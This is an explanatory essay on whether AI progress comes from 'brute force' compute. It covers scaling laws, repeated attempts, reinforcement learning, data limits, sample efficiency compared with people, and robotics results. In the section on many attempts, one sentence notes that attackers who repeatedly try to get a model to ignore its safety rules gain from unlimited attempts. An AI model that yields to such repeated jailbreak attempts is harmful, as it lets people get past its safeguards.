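Training models on new kinds of work takes computing power and a dependable way to grade the results. Critics call this reliance on computing "brute force", a phrase that covers three uses of computing power. Developers can train a larger model on more text, let a finished model make more attempts at each problem, or give a model more trial and error in reinforcement learning. The gains differ so much that a poor result from one is weak evidence about the others.

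### The case for brute force

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that, throughout 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more and more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Researchers who had spent years building human understanding of chess into their programs objected that this was "brute force" and not how people play. Search also beat knowledge-based methods in Go 20 years later, with the help of self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

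Sutton's explanation is economic. Researchers usually plan around the computing power available today, so building in knowledge gives them the quickest improvement. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and the built-in knowledge later gets in the way of methods that could use more computing power.

Sutton's essay lists only successes, so it can't show how often extra computing failed to help. He names two kinds of method that improve with scale, search and learning, but doesn't claim that every method does. People still had to invent good versions of both.

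Robotics may be a new example. Hindustan Times reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a general model, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from its predecessor's 27.6%. Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an Anthropic employee who concluded that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too".

### What a larger training run buys

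A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data or its computing budget. The best-known one comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average next-token penalty, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the penalty that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure what a novelist will name the next character. The other two terms are the error from having too few parameters and the error from having too little training text.

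The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size, they give:

| Source of the penalty | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Ten times as much of both |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable text | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Too few parameters | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Too little text | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.81 |

The computing needed for training grows with N × D, so the larger run needs 100 times as much. It lowers the total penalty by only 6% but halves the part that a better model could remove.

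These constants are now mainly of historical interest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from the original charts and found that the published formula didn't fit it. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants had distorted the predictions. Margins of error as narrow as those stated would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

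*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits the smaller runs and gets about 1.91 for E, with exponents of 0.35 and 0.46. With those values, the same hundredfold increase in computing removes 59% of the avoidable penalty instead of half, but the penalty at Chinchilla's size is smaller, about 0.12 instead of 0.25. Nobody can measure E directly, so estimates of how much more pretraining can improve models are much less certain than the smooth curves make them look. The estimates also assume that developers can find ten times as much good text, which may be harder than paying for the computing.

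### Small improvements in prediction

The average penalty doesn't show which tokens a model has learned to predict. Suppose a 1,000-token passage includes a worked problem, and only ten of the tokens depend on the reasoning. If a better model raises the probability of each from 1% to 90%, the penalty on each falls by ln 90, or 4.5. The average over the passage falls by only 0.045, about 2% of Chinchilla's total. Yet the chance of getting all ten right rises from one in 10²⁰ to 35%.

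The penalty could instead fall by the same amount because the model guesses boilerplate slightly better, with no gain in reasoning. The penalty alone therefore can't show whether reasoning has improved.

Small gains in accuracy also matter more in long tasks, where errors add up, but mainly once a model gets nearly every step right. Raising accuracy per step from 98% to 99% doubles the number of steps a model can be expected to finish, while raising it from 80% to 81% adds less than one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* points out that leading models already exceed 80% on many short tests, where the gains look small. The same study found that accuracy per step changes during long tasks, so these figures are only approximate.

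### The claim that reliability is unaffordable

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, draw a much gloomier conclusion from scaling laws. They use an earlier one, which OpenAI published in 2020. It has no fixed term E, so the penalty simply falls in proportion to 1/N^α. Halving it then takes

2^(1/α) times the resources

OpenAI's exponents were 0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for computing. Even at 0.1, which is higher than all three, halving the penalty takes 1,024 times the resources. At 0.05, it takes about a million times. Monte Carlo simulation, a standard scientific method based on random sampling, has an exponent of 0.5, so halving its error takes four times the resources, and scientists already regard that as slow. Coveney and Succi conclude that making language models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

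Critics replied that a penalty isn't supposed to reach zero. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, answer that including the fixed term makes matters worse. As a model improves, the fixed term makes up more of what is left, so the same percentage reduction gets harder:

effective exponent = α × (avoidable penalty ÷ total penalty)

This is correct. With the published Chinchilla constants, the avoidable share is 13% and the effective exponent is about 0.04.

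One proposed reason for small exponents is that the data has many dimensions. Covering a line twice as densely takes twice as many points, but a square takes four times as many and a space of d dimensions takes 2^d times as many. In a simple model, this gives an exponent of about 4/d. If the meaningful variation in text has around 100 dimensions, the exponent is again 0.04.

The argument's weakness is its target of halving the total penalty. Chinchilla's penalty of 1.94 can't fall by half, however much computing power is used, if 1.69 of it is unpredictable, and a scientist doesn't need a model that can guess novelists' choices. The effective exponent approaches zero as a model approaches perfect prediction, so a small exponent doesn't show that the model is unreliable. Coveney and Succi concede that the penalty is only a "pseudo-metric" and that lowering it doesn't necessarily improve a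 model's answers. By the same reasoning, answers could improve substantially even if the penalty barely falls.

Coveney and Succi's main example was GPT-4.5, which cost users 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o and, in their view, gained nothing substantial in mathematics or science. But on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 138, eight points above the last version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1 had reached 143 two months earlier with the help of reinforcement learning. Coveney and Succi were right that pretraining alone had become an expensive way to improve, but wrong to treat this as a limit on language models.

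Later models have become better and cheaper to run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific computing, at less than a third of the cost. The mathematical results of 2026 met a stricter standard than most science. Much of their reliability came from computer checks, so the argument that these models are limited by their design still has some force for work that nobody can check automatically.

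### Many attempts at one problem

Computing power can also help after training. If each independent attempt at a problem has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

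Someone still has to find the correct answer among the 300. A proof checker or a set of software tests can do that. Without one, picking an attempt at random succeeds only 1% of the time. Choosing the most common answer helps only if that answer is right. If the model gives the right answer 1% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, more attempts make that wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

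Success rates on real collections of problems also rise more slowly than in the table. If half the problems have a success rate of 10% per attempt and the other half 0.01%, then after 300 attempts the model will have solved practically all of the first half but only 3% of the second. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with more attempts, but the average over many problems falls much more gradually because a few are extremely hard. The same pattern appears when attackers repeatedly try to get a model to ignore its safety rules, so unlimited attempts help them too.

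A longer chain of thought uses computing power differently from repeated attempts, because each step can build on the last and correct it. Both methods cost money every time someone uses the model, whereas a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all users. Three hundred attempts may be worth the money to prove a famous theorem, but not to recommend a restaurant.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

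Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own repeated attempts at problems, but researchers disagree about what this adds. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. They concluded that the training had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach.

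For example, suppose a model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 0.5%. Training raises its success rate on A to 90% but, by favouring the methods that work on A, lowers its success rate on B to zero. The trained model is far better on a first attempt, but given 1,000 attempts, the original has a 99% chance of solving B and the trained model has no chance.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it then solved some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt.

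The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a new ability. If a task has 20 steps and the original model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it completes the task about 82% of the time. The original model could already do every step some of the time, but for anyone who needs the whole task done, the ability is new. The evidence from Yue and colleagues therefore shows a limit on what short training runs add to particular models, but doesn't establish a limit on the method itself.

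However, the method takes a lot of computing power. A model gets 30,000 penalties to learn from in a pretraining text of 30,000 tokens, but it may get only one verdict, right or wrong, from an attempt of the same length at a mathematics problem.

Patel says AI companies are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks will produce general problem-solving skills. He doubts that the skills will carry over everywhere, and points to the slow progress of agents that operate ordinary websites. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item, but a thousand copies can't practise at Amazon's checkout because Amazon would block them, so developers have to build imitation websites. Patel expects this obstacle to shrink once models can build the imitations themselves. Fable 5.2's result with robots is some evidence that skills carry over, since Anthropic says it never explicitly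 trained the model for some of the tasks it can now do.

### How fast models are improving

The Epoch Capabilities Index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, about six points above the earlier trend.

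Three of Epoch AI's four measures show progress accelerating, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, shows no acceleration. The faster progress can't be credited to any one kind of brute force, because Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing per answer within the same few months.

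METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to look for a more recent change. Mowshowitz quotes its main conclusions from November 2026 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't cause this. It attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and roughly estimates that share at 80%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

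Computing power kept growing, but progress sped up without a matching change in that growth. This weakens the claim that progress comes only from ever larger amounts of computing. AI assistants also use computing power, but to run experiments and write code rather than to enlarge the next model.

The estimate is uncertain, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The acceleration also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. Infobae reports METR's warnings that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers easily checked tasks, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to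 The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR treats those polls as very weak evidence.

### Power, chips and money

Larger training runs will eventually meet physical limits. The power a run needs is

power = operations ÷ (operations per joule × duration in seconds)

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. It found that electricity and chip production were the tightest constraints. If future processors manage 2 × 10¹² useful operations per joule, a 100-day run of that size would draw about 12 gigawatts, roughly the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors. A company could spread the run over several sites or let it take longer, but each further tenfold increase in operations would need ten times the power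 unless chips became more efficient.

A 10,000-fold increase in computing power cuts the avoidable penalty to about a quarter of its original size, according to the published Chinchilla formula. That is a small gain for so much computing power if nothing else improves, and a company would probably use much of that power for reinforcement learning and experiments instead.

Chips already limit some developers, and the memory shortage makes this worse. DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that his company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gives it a lead of about seven months in capabilities. The seven-month lead probably understates the value of the extra computing power, because a follower can learn from methods the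 leaders have already tried and from the answers their models produce.

Funding has so far kept pace with the growth in computing power. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Revenue growth this fast can pay for much larger data centres, but not indefinitely. A training budget of $5 billion that tripled every year would pass $1 trillion in the fifth year.

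METR saw no evidence that computing power, data or a lack of better algorithms would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in that assessment, which changed several times as more data arrived. Companies could also choose to slow down before they reach a physical limit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

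### New ideas or more scale

Ilya Sutskever, whose 2012 work on image recognition helped make the case for scaling, thinks scale alone is no longer enough. Transformer quotes him as saying that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs is working on one alternative, systems that predict an abstract description of what happens next instead of the exact words or pixels. Succi and colleagues also favour such "world models". A robot using an early version from Meta moved objects it had never seen before, but nobody has shown that the approach can match language models at general work.

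Supporters of scaling reply that it tends to solve research problems. Patel, who is sceptical himself, summarises their view that old problems in language processing, each with its own specialists, were solved once companies put enough computing power into one general method. They expect the same to happen with learning from few examples and learning on the job.

The history of reasoning models supports both sides. Pretraining had become a costly way to improve models, and a different training method more than doubled the pace of improvement. That method was useful because developers could apply it to large pretrained models and put far more computing into it. METR's findings fit the same pattern. Progress at Anthropic sped up because research became more productive, but much of the help came from models that years of scaling had made possible.

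## How much data and experience models need compared with people

Larger training runs need more text as well as more chips, while people learn to talk and reason from a tiny fraction of that amount. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data or experience. Supporters and critics of language models mostly agree that the models have poor sample efficiency during training, but disagree about whether this limits them.

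The size of the gap depends on how many words a person hears and reads. The assumptions in the table below are 18 years of listening and reading, four tokens for every three words, and a training run of 15 trillion tokens.

| Words per day | Words by age 18 | Training text compared with the person's |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 66 million | 171,000 times as much |
| 30,000 | 197 million | 57,000 times as much |
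| 100,000 | 657 million | 17,000 times as much |

With Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens, each ratio would be more than 50% larger. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, give a smaller gap of three or four orders of magnitude, but they describe models from around 2023, and training sets have grown since. Patel puts the ratio at a round million, which is hard to reach by counting words.

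These ratios compare how much data models and people receive, but don't account for how much they learn from it. A leading model learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and a great deal of law and chemistry, and no 18-year-old knows all of this. A fairer test is to give a model only as much text as a person gets.

### Training on a child's supply of text

Children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. In *Call for Papers*, Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) announced the BabyLM competition for language models. Two of its tracks limit training to 10 million or 100 million words, from sources chosen to resemble what children hear.

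The limit is on text, not computing power, so a developer can train on the same text repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that up to four passes are almost as good as new text, after which the gains shrink quickly. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that further passes make a model worse at predicting text it hasn't seen, because it overfits, or learns peculiarities of the training text that don't hold elsewhere.

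In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for ways around this with 200 million tokens, about as many as the person in the middle row of the table encounters by age 14. They made weight decay, which keeps the weights small, up to 30 times as strong as usual. Larger models then kept improving where they had previously overfitted. They also trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, which helps because each model picks up different patterns. They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination, even with unlimited computing power.

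Running many models for every answer would take a lot of computation, but a single small model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the gain. On mathematical web text, a group of models trained on 4 billion tokens beat a model trained the ordinary way on 73 billion. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that ten models trained on 100 million tokens matched an ordinary model trained on a billion.

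These methods can take a very long time. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, studied the batch size, which is the amount of text the software processes before each adjustment of the weights. Small batches make the adjustments noisier, which seems to delay overfitting. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, smaller batches raised the number of useful passes over a billion tokens from 8 to 20. Further changes, such as joining the documents in a new order on every pass, raised it to 32. But the adjustments have to happen one after another, so extra processors can speed up training only so much. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters could take more than 20 years to learn nearly all it can from 10 trillion tokens.

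A tenfold gain would cut the middle ratio in the table from 57,000 to 5,700. This assumes the gain holds at a much larger scale, which Kim and colleagues' fitted curves suggest but no published experiment has tested. Even then, the model would only match one trained on ten times as much text, and that model may still be worse than a person.

Gwern suggests that people need so little data because the brain is an enormously oversized network that learns from a small amount of varied experience. Kim and colleagues succeeded with oversized models, which is consistent with this idea, but their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

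### When public text runs out

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for the value of training on the same text more than once. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they train models on far more text than is efficient for the models' size.

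Rough arithmetic still supports that range. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while web text grows only 3%. If developers enlarge models and training sets at the same rate, four times the computing requires twice as much text. A training set of 23.8 trillion tokens that doubled every year from 2026 would reach 300 trillion in less than four years. The leading companies may already use larger sets than Beam's, so they could reach that size sooner.

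A shortage of text would mainly slow pretraining. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, so it needs suitable tasks rather than text.

### Tasks a model can repeat cheaply

Patel argues that a suitable task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point. This matters because methods such as DeepSeek's compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. When all the attempts start the same way, a higher reward probably reflects something the model did. But if a thousand agents each ran a shop in a different town, the most profitable shop might just have had the richest customers, and the results would take a year to arrive.

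Computer use, meaning operating ordinary programs and websites, lagged behind coding partly because live websites don't reset for another thousand attempts. Patel also attributes the lag to good visual material being scarcer in pretraining and to video filling the context window faster than text.

Models have become better at using computers since Patel wrote about it in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a computer-use test that gives partial credit. Zvi Mowshowitz reports 55% under strict scoring. Practice on imitation websites, which Patel expected to help, may partly explain the improvement.

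Elections and similar work can't be repeated in this way, so a model would have to learn from a few ambiguous cases or bring the necessary skill from other training. Patel doubts that skills carry over that far, partly because Dario Amodei remarked that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into this remark, which was about the length of the context, not the difficulty of the work.

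### Twenty hours behind the wheel

Yann LeCun wrote in a post on 22 November 2026 that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, whereas companies have billions of hours of training data and still no "level-5" car (NDTV, 2026). A level-5 car can drive itself anywhere a person could, in any conditions. LeCun was replying to Elon Musk, who had greeted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the arrival of superintelligence. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

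Driverless taxis already carry passengers in some cities, but they needed far more practice than a teenager learning to drive. Transformer reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, while Florida requires learners to complete 50 supervised hours. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the road miles amount to 8 million hours, 160,000 times Florida's requirement. This overstates the gap, since much of that distance was ordinary taxi service and Waymo has to meet a higher standard than a new driver. Waymo's system is not a language model, so the comparison applies to neural networks in general.

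One of LeCun's critics replied on X that the 17-year-old "had 17 years of training". LeCun's own figures support this. According to Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, he estimates that a child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years and takes in 2 megabytes of visual data a second. That comes to 115 terabytes, compared with 60 terabytes for 20 trillion tokens of training text, so a four-year-old has received more bytes of data than a language model. But what a child sees barely changes from one moment to the next, so the byte count greatly overstates the amount of new information. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason.

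Earlier experience makes the 20 hours much less surprising. This point doesn't refute LeCun's argument, because he concludes from the same figures that machines should learn how the physical world works before they learn particular tasks.

Another reply is that evolution prepares people to learn. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits. At the storage rate Morris and colleagues measured, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold nearly five times as much. Genes can therefore pass on little detailed knowledge, and none about cars, but they can build a brain that learns well and guide what it pays attention to. Transformer notes that newborns already prefer patterns that look like faces. Evolution may explain why people learn quickly, but developers would still have to find an equally good learning method.

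Supporters of scaling also point out that a company trains a model once for all its users. Training on 15 trillion tokens comes to only 15,000 tokens per session if the model is used for a billion sessions. That is a good answer to the complaint that training is wasteful, but it doesn't help with tasks where the data doesn't exist.

Their better argument is that a trained model can learn quickly from its context window. In this comparison, pretraining corresponds to childhood, and the 20 driving lessons to the practice a trained model needs for a new task. Recent experiments with robots measure that practice directly.

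### Robots that learn from a few attempts

In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed the 42 tasks of the simulated robot test on which Claude Fable 5.2 beat most specialised systems. The tasks test precision, memory, long sequences of actions, unfamiliar scenes and open-ended instructions. In one, the robot has to remember an object that has disappeared on a conveyor belt and later pick out a matching one.

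By Anthropic's own measurement, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, far ahead of Claude Opus 5.5's 39.4% and GPT-6 Astra's 29.8%. This is evidence against the view that language models can't deal with the physical world, but an average can hide weaknesses on particular kinds of task. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined an earlier result in which GPT-6 Astra briefly led the public ranking. The model did very well on tasks that need "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. Anthropic's table doesn't break down Fable 5.2's score in this way.

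*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, measured how much a model improves with practice. Claude Opus 5.5 controlled a robot by writing code and kept a folder of notes and useful programs between attempts. Its weights stayed fixed, and the only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded. After at most 48 practice attempts per task, its success rate on new layouts rose from 26.4% to 84.1%.

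In one task, the robot had to take a mahjong tile from a stack and stand it at the end of a row. Nobody told the model that the tile also had to be the right way up. The model compared images from a failed attempt and a successful one, found that the symbol was upside down in the failed one, and identified which end of the tile was the top. After one more round, in which it also corrected the gripper's timing, every practice attempt succeeded.

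Some of what the model learned carried over to other tasks. In a separate experiment, it tried each task only once and kept general lessons. After the first ten tasks, its success rate on the last twelve, which it had not yet tried, had risen from 24% to 47%.

The 84.1% somewhat overstates typical performance, because Bagherieh and colleagues had the model practise each task in five runs and used the notes from the most successful one. Those runs allow up to 240 attempts per task, which is still very little experience by the standards of neural network training. The ability also depends on the model. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reached only 19.8% with its own notes, but 42.7% with notes written by Opus.

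Bagherieh and colleagues also tried Opus 5.5 on a physical robot arm, without practice. It succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, compared with 49 and 30 for two models trained specifically to control robots. It could recover from errors that ended the other models' trials, but it still succeeded in 94 without this help. However, its successful trials took an average of 280 seconds, 211 of them spent reasoning, while the specialised models needed about a minute or less. It also can't change a movement once it has started, so a car driven this way would crash.

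Other tests found larger gaps in physical skill. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November test in which nine leading models controlled a simulated humanoid after five practice runs per task. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 trials with a dishwasher the models put only five dishes in the rack. In its own experiment, Anthropic found that people could learn, with some practice, to steer a robot dog to gently nudge a beach ball home, while Claude struggled to make the constant small corrections needed.

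Fast learning within a context is therefore a good answer to LeCun when the robot can stop while the model thinks, but it doesn't yet answer his points about driving and the eight-year-old who can load a washing machine. More robot data may help, and companies have only begun to collect it. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* reports that the Chinese firm Maniformer, founded in February 2026, already has over a million hours of recordings and pays people about $12 per usable hour of housework.

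### World models

LeCun's preferred alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, converts what a camera sees into a vector. A second network receives that vector and a possible action, and predicts the vector for what the camera will see next. Training reduces the distance between the two:

penalty = |predicted vector − actual vector|²

A model that generates video has to predict every pixel, including the movement of each leaf on a tree. The encoder can leave out such details, which should let the system learn more about what matters from the same footage. But the encoder could also give every scene the same vector, which would make the predictions always correct but useless, so the training method has to prevent this. To plan, the system predicts the results of several actions and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to its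 goal.

According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), LeCun's company AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion and plans applications in industrial control, robotics and health care, though LeCun said in June that this is "not going to happen next year". The main result so far is Meta's robot that moved unfamiliar objects. According to Transformer, planning with world models works only for fairly short, specific tasks for now.

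LeCun's case against language models has also weakened. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that he said in February that they can't predict the consequences of actions. In Apple's tests, Opus 5.5 had to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl lay upside down on a bin and was too wide to grip. The model reasoned that pushing the bowl off the edge "would drop it onto the plate", so it slid the plate against the bin and pushed the bowl, which landed on the plate. A language model can evidently make some predictions of this kind, though a JEPA might one day make them faster or from less data.

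### Trial and error, and explicit rules

Some researchers want machines to learn mainly from trial and error, without human text. One well-known method, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s, is temporal difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate of how well things will turn out and corrects it after every step:

correction = reward just received + new estimate − old estimate

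Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60%, then at 50% after its opponent's reply. It can lower its estimate for the earlier position before the game ends. The program can therefore learn from every move, whereas the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used gives a single score for a whole attempt.

Programs that learned by trial and error play Go better than any person, but a computer can easily play millions of games of Go. In the physical world, a learner that starts with no knowledge needs even more practice than one that has read about the task. Trial and error therefore removes the need for human text but not for a great deal of experience. A good world model could reduce that need by letting the learner try actions in simulation first.

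Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic. A program that contains the rule for addition needs no examples of sums and makes no mistakes with twenty-digit numbers. But somebody has to supply the rules. Transformer describes a program for diagnosing infections that researchers built in the 1970s from hundreds of rules doctors gave them. The program lacked any knowledge the doctors couldn't put into words.

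Language models are good at filling that gap, so the two methods are now often used together. The most impressive result for explicit rules so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in which Claude suggested ideas and Lean, a system of explicit logical rules, checked every step.
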